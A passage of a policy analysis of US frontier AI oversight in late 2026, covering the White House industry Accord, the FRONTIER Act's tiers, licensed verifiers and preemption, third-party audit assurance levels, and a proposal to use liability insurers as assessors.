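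The Accord also came largely from one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped shape it. Meta had refused to sign the European code a year earlier, but it was evidently willing to accept outside checks when it could help choose the terms and would face no fine for breaking them.

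### Dates, but no penalties

On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. They agreed on the following dates, which Stan lists from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
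| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. By New Year's Day it should be clear whether each company has hired an auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim" to hold one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

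It is also odd that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may check a company against rules the company has just written. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. If these are demanding, the audits could become much more useful, and legislators would have standards ready to adopt.

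Outsiders may find it hard to track any of this. A separate voluntary scheme, under which the government reviews frontier models, was still confidential in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president that month to publish it. Researchers could study the 2023 commitments only because the promises, and some of the companies' actions on them, were public.

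### What officials say about a law

The Accord says that it may make sense over time to turn the four steps into laws or regulations. Zuckerberg called the Accord a start. The politicians standing beside him were less encouraging. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a voluntary statement of principles and said that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate". He added that agreement in Congress had been hard to reach and that frontier companies had already made much of its work from 2024 obsolete.

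The same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology. The vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

While the executives were in Washington, the Senate had a chance to consider a binding alternative. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

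- The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give it access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to block the bill. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that any federal standard also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, which could mean preempting SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Cruz was working with senators from both parties on his own bill on catastrophic risks.

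Not all Republicans agree with Johnson. Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing of models before release. Senator Thom Tillis suggested finding out which rules the industry could accept for itself and adding some form of certification, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Some members of Congress therefore support turning the companies' measures into law, but the people who control the timetable have not committed to doing so.

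### Did the promises prepare the laws or set their limits?

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that companies' promises made later laws easier to pass. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and California passed a law requiring them the following year. Legislators did not have to invent the idea, and they could cite the companies' own behaviour to show that it was practical. The European code uses the same basic design. The hair-dryer standard helped federal regulators in a similar way, but it set requirements for the dryer itself, while a safety framework mostly specifies what a company has to write down.

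That difference is the best argument for the opposite view. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies publish and follow a safety framework but let them decide what it requires. Legislators often backed down from proposals that went further than the companies wanted. They dropped audits from both laws, and New York gave up its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. On this view, the voluntary commitments made it easy for lawmakers to require little more than companies had already promised.

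In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or agreed to testing with a federal agency. Companies could then have satisfied a state law by joining a voluntary scheme. California did not adopt the idea in that form, although SB 53 does let companies follow some federal reporting rules in place of its own.

Neither view fits all the evidence. If companies had dictated SB 53, it would probably not have included incident reports, whistleblower protection or penalties for false statements, which were not part of the usual frameworks. And legislators may have dropped the audits for reasons unrelated to the companies' promises. Few qualified auditors existed, companies opposed the cost, and Newsom had already vetoed one ambitious bill. Legislators had good reason to think they could pass only a modest law.

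The European comparison shows only that the companies' promises did not set an upper limit on what a government could require. The same companies had made the same promises in Seoul, yet the EU ended up with much larger fines, named risks and some external evaluation. But the EU had agreed on its binding duties before the Seoul summit, so its officials were using company practice to fill in the details of an existing law. California's legislators were still trying to pass a law and were using company practice to win support for it, which left them in a weaker position to ask for more.

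The evidence that the Accord forestalled federal law is suggestive but incomplete. On the day of the signing, Johnson praised the Accord to reporters without committing to any legislation, and Cruz blocked a binding bill. But Cruz's stated objections were about the board's powers and state laws, and he and the administration had resisted AI regulation long before September. The Accord may have given them a better public answer without changing what they did.

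## Third-party AI audits and bills to license the auditors

The companies that signed the White House Accord have until December 31, 2026 to hire external auditors, but nobody has settled what an audit of an AI company should involve. Outside organisations already test some frontier models, mostly on terms the developers set. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve private verifiers, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones.

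### What outside assessors do now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits than those now in use. It reports that most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. These assessors can try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, but they cannot see how the company trained the model, whether staff followed the safety framework, or how well the company protects its model weights.

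Some developers give assessors more access, usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can then substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Readers of a favourable result often cannot tell whether the developer held back a worse one.

Who pays for an AI evaluation depends on the evaluator. Taxpayers fund government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Commercial assessors charge the developer. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to look urgently for alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient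 auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work in which a third party has deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor must verify the company's safety and security claims, and also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit should cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

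| Level | What the auditor can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Recommended soon for the leading companies |
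| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

So in January even the best available audit could not rule out the kind of deception PIP practised on TÜV Rheinland. AI audits also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a model, or the software around it, days after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, that the conclusion lapse when one of them fails, and that automated monitoring continue between the deeper reviews.

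### Evaluations, audits and certificates

News reports and company announcements tend to use "audit" for several different checks, each of which can be accurate without covering what a reader most wants to know.

| Check | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What one model can do, and how it behaves in tests | The company's security and decisions, and later changes to the model |
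| Audit against a company's own framework | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether the promises were strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether any particular model is safe |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent that businesses use | How the developer of the underlying model trained and protected it |
| UL 3115 certificate | A product that uses AI | Models that a developer uses only internally |

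AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that links its certificate to insurance. UL 3115 comes from UL Solutions, the commercial testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. Both could help a hospital or a bank choose what to buy, but the public would learn little from them about the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover, such as an unreleased model escaping its developer's control.

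The audit promised in the Accord is closest to the second row of the table. The Accord does not specify how much access the auditor gets or how confident it has to be, so a company could satisfy the wording with an audit well short of AAL-1.

Assessment organisations want more than that. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company all contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The paper appeared eight months before the Accord, and its recommendations include several things the Accord lacks:

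- access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff
- a stated level of assurance for each audit
- a standard form of report, with a redacted version for outsiders
- accreditation of auditors, and a body like the PCAOB that can take it away

These organisations would gain work or influence if AI companies had to buy more auditing, so their view of how much auditing is needed deserves some skepticism. But the last item would restrict the auditors themselves, so self-interest explains it less easily.

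### Private verifiers with a government licence

The idea of licensing auditors is older than the Accord. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete over methods and price. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon fall behind (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). OSHA's exposure limits are an example of the outdated rules they want to avoid.

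Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version called "private governance," which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation, in which the private regulators are independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom gets its funding from philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers.

Legislators have taken up the idea in four places, with quite different results.

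| | California's SB 813 | Connecticut | Virginia | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Failed | Law, as a pilot lasting several years | A state commission is to study the model | Bill |
| Who approves the verifiers | The state attorney general | The consumer-protection department, up to five | Undecided | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | Undecided | The developer |
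| What a pass earns | A shield against lawsuits | Help in court, short of full protection | Undecided | No legal protection for the developer |

SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot use a safe harbour as a reward, whereas Hadfield and Clark's scheme would have made oversight compulsory. A reward is easier to pass into law, but it can weaken other reasons to be careful. Without a safe harbour, a developer has a reason to add a cheap safeguard that the certifier's standard does not mention, since it might prevent an expensive lawsuit. A complete shield from lawsuits removes that reason, while Connecticut's weaker protection preserves more of it.

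### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) goes furthest of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
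| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
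| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit covers whether a company substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor must have relevant expertise but needs no licence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The company must hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to work on its premises or take limited notes. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

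An IVO must go further and judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's biggest improvement on the state laws is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, whereas SB 53 leaves those requirements to each company.

The test of "good enough" is weaker than it may seem, however. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A simple reading would allow a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. Many people would object to running that risk, especially if they would get few of the benefits.

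A poor assessment would not automatically stop a release either. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO then has a week to say whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the government a report that includes the IVO's opinion. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing these steps or misrepresenting the facts. It sets no fine for declining to make a recommended fix, though the Under Secretary's regulations could require fixes in some circumstances. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the developer still decides for itself whether to release a dangerous model.

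An IVO that finds an imminent danger would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

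### How a verifier would lose its licence

Supporters of licensing rely on the government to remove verifiers that pass everyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan it submitted to get the licence was materially misleading, or it strayed from that plan in a way that damaged its work.
- It had lost its independence from the AI industry.
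- Its methods had become obsolete.
- It had not met its obligations under the Act.
- Models it verified fell short of the required level of safety.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses. The IVO also sends each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot quietly suppress it.

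The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the re-checks in the Gujarat experiment, except that the bill doesn't require the checks to be regular or random. Leniency would also be harder to prove than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney again, because two competent IVOs might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

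The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A French court held TÜV Rheinland responsible for negligence, but an IVO would not be liable for negligence alone. Few firms might take the work without this protection, because one lawsuit could cost more than an entire audit firm is worth. But the protection also means that a careless IVO would risk very little money, though it could still lose its licence and reputation.

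### A higher floor, or a ceiling on the states?

Much of the opposition to the bill concerns preemption. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers.

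This would affect frontier AI laws in three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's, New York's and the newest, Illinois's. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, a requirement that legislators dropped from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three laws as targets of the preemption clause. The word "new" might let a state argue that its existing law survives, but the sponsors evidently did not intend that.

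| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the safety framework | Each company decides, though New York's office can issue rules | The Under Secretary sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | No audit required | Yearly audit; licensed IVO for the very largest |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million per violation per day |
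| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes, if the danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protected in California | No provision |

On paper, the federal bill is stronger than SB 53 or the final RAISE Act in most respects. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million instead of $1 million. The bill's advantage over Illinois law is smaller because Illinois already requires audits. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, since it falls outside the three areas.

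The timing is a more serious problem. ARI points out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. The deadlines in the bill bear this out. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the main events would be:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States can no longer enforce the affected duties |
| Late August 2027 | The government's rules on frameworks and IVO licences are due |
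| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework and hired an auditor |
| March 1, 2029, if the first suitable IVO gets its licence a year earlier | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |

Developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start. But for up to a year, there might be no law in the United States requiring them to follow a safety framework. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

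In the longer term, states could not respond if the federal rules turned out to be weak. The June discussion draft that preceded the bill would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. The Act also relies heavily on an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, and the recent history of the CPSC shows how quickly new leadership can drop an agency's plans.

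The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Act would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them. Under the bill as introduced, states could not regulate them either, because the ban on state rules applies to developers of AI models of any size.

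The sponsors may be changing course. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a section-by-section summary Trahan published on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, making the federal rules a minimum. The text introduced in July would instead raise the requirements on most developers after a gap, and then stop states from raising them further.

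### Who wants the bill

The sponsors argue that developers need one clear national standard. OpenAI has made a similar case for months. In June it published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third parties to assess AI developers' work.

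OpenAI's support is better evidence that private practice can lead to law than anything the companies promised in the Accord, because a leading developer has backed a legal duty on itself. It also fits the theory that companies that already take precautions want to bind their rivals. But OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, and preemption would relieve it of state laws at the same time. Its support therefore does not show that it would accept compulsory audits if states could still require more.

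State legislators have been much less enthusiastic. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the discussion draft. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. But in February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. As this case shows, the federal government can evidently discourage state laws without preempting them.

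The FRONTIER Act has not advanced far. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 and had recorded no further action by early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). As of September 17, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were drafting a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act unless the House and Senate pass it in the next few weeks.

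### Weil's case for insurers instead

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees that private experts should assess frontier developers but thinks licensed verifiers are the wrong ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the leading proposals, developers choose and pay their verifiers.
2. Verifiers then compete for clients by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did.
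3. Customers will not correct this. UL's clients pay for their own tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. Much of the danger from AI falls on people who never chose to use it.
4. The government could police the verifiers only if it had enough expertise and independence to second-guess them. If it had both, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers at all.
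5. The assessor should therefore be someone who loses money when the assessment is wrong.

Weil proposes giving this role to liability insurers. Frontier developers would have to carry a minimum amount of insurance against harm to others and would get no immunity. Insurers would have reason to judge the danger accurately, because they would have to pay the claims if they underestimated it and could lose clients to cheaper rivals if they overestimated it. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, monitor the developer throughout the policy and make cover conditional on fixing problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, as it already does for other kinds of insurance.

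Compulsory insurance would also address a weakness in liability law. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a judgment larger than that gives it no additional reason to be careful. Insurance would make more money available to pay the judgment.

Weil concedes that this does not work for the worst disasters. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so beyond a certain point it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover and its models pose two risks:

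| Risk | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected damage per year | Expected cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for two-thirds of the expected damage but only about 2% of the insurer's expected costs. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to the public but would save the insurer only $500,000, so an insurer would reasonably concentrate on the accident.

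For this reason Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. Frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do, with the government covering losses above some limit. Courts could award heavy damages after near misses. Weil says many precautions, such as better security against model theft, reduce both extreme and smaller risks. That is plausible for security, but some dangers, such as a model helping to design a new pathogen, may need precautions that smaller claims would never prompt.

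### How well the insurance proposal stands up

Weil argues that insurers could cover AI without a record of past losses, as they did with satellite launches. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers can charge more where the evidence is thin, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to assess. Policies usually last a year, and a major change such as a new training run could trigger a fresh assessment. Weil also argues that premiums would be small compared with what developers already spend on computing.

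Nuclear insurance is a weaker precedent. Weil cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which insurers formed pools to cover reactors that had never melted down. But the Act also capped the industry's liability and put the government behind most of the cover, so insurers priced only a small part of the worst risk.

Insurers' own safety schemes give the proposal mixed support. Manufacturers were already paying UL for tests while it was still tied to insurers, so it was not a pure case of insurers paying for honest assessments. But pilots could avoid UL's aircraft registry by going uninsured, and the registry's failure favours Weil's insistence that insurance be compulsory.

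A harder problem is that an insurer pays only when a victim can win a claim. If someone uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack, a court may blame the attacker, or the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The insurer would then measure the risk of losing a lawsuit, which could be much smaller than the risk to the public. Insurers also need to spread losses across many customers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A rival insurer could win one of them by charging too little, and it could be years before a large claim exposed the mistake.

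The fourth premise is also too strong, because a government can catch lenient assessors without repeating every assessment. The PCAOB inspects only a sample of audits, and that seems to be enough to improve auditors' work. A public body for AI would still need some excellent technical staff, but far fewer than it would need to assess every developer itself. One could fairly worry that it would not stay independent, but the same worry applies to the officials who supervise insurers.

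Insurers and auditors could also work together. Weil suggests that an insurer could hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. Weil says connecting verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act. The amendment would have to address the clause that protects IVOs from lawsuits. As written, that clause covers "all claims for loss" from a catastrophe involving a model the IVO assessed, so an insurer that was also the licensed verifier might try to use it to avoid paying on its own policy.
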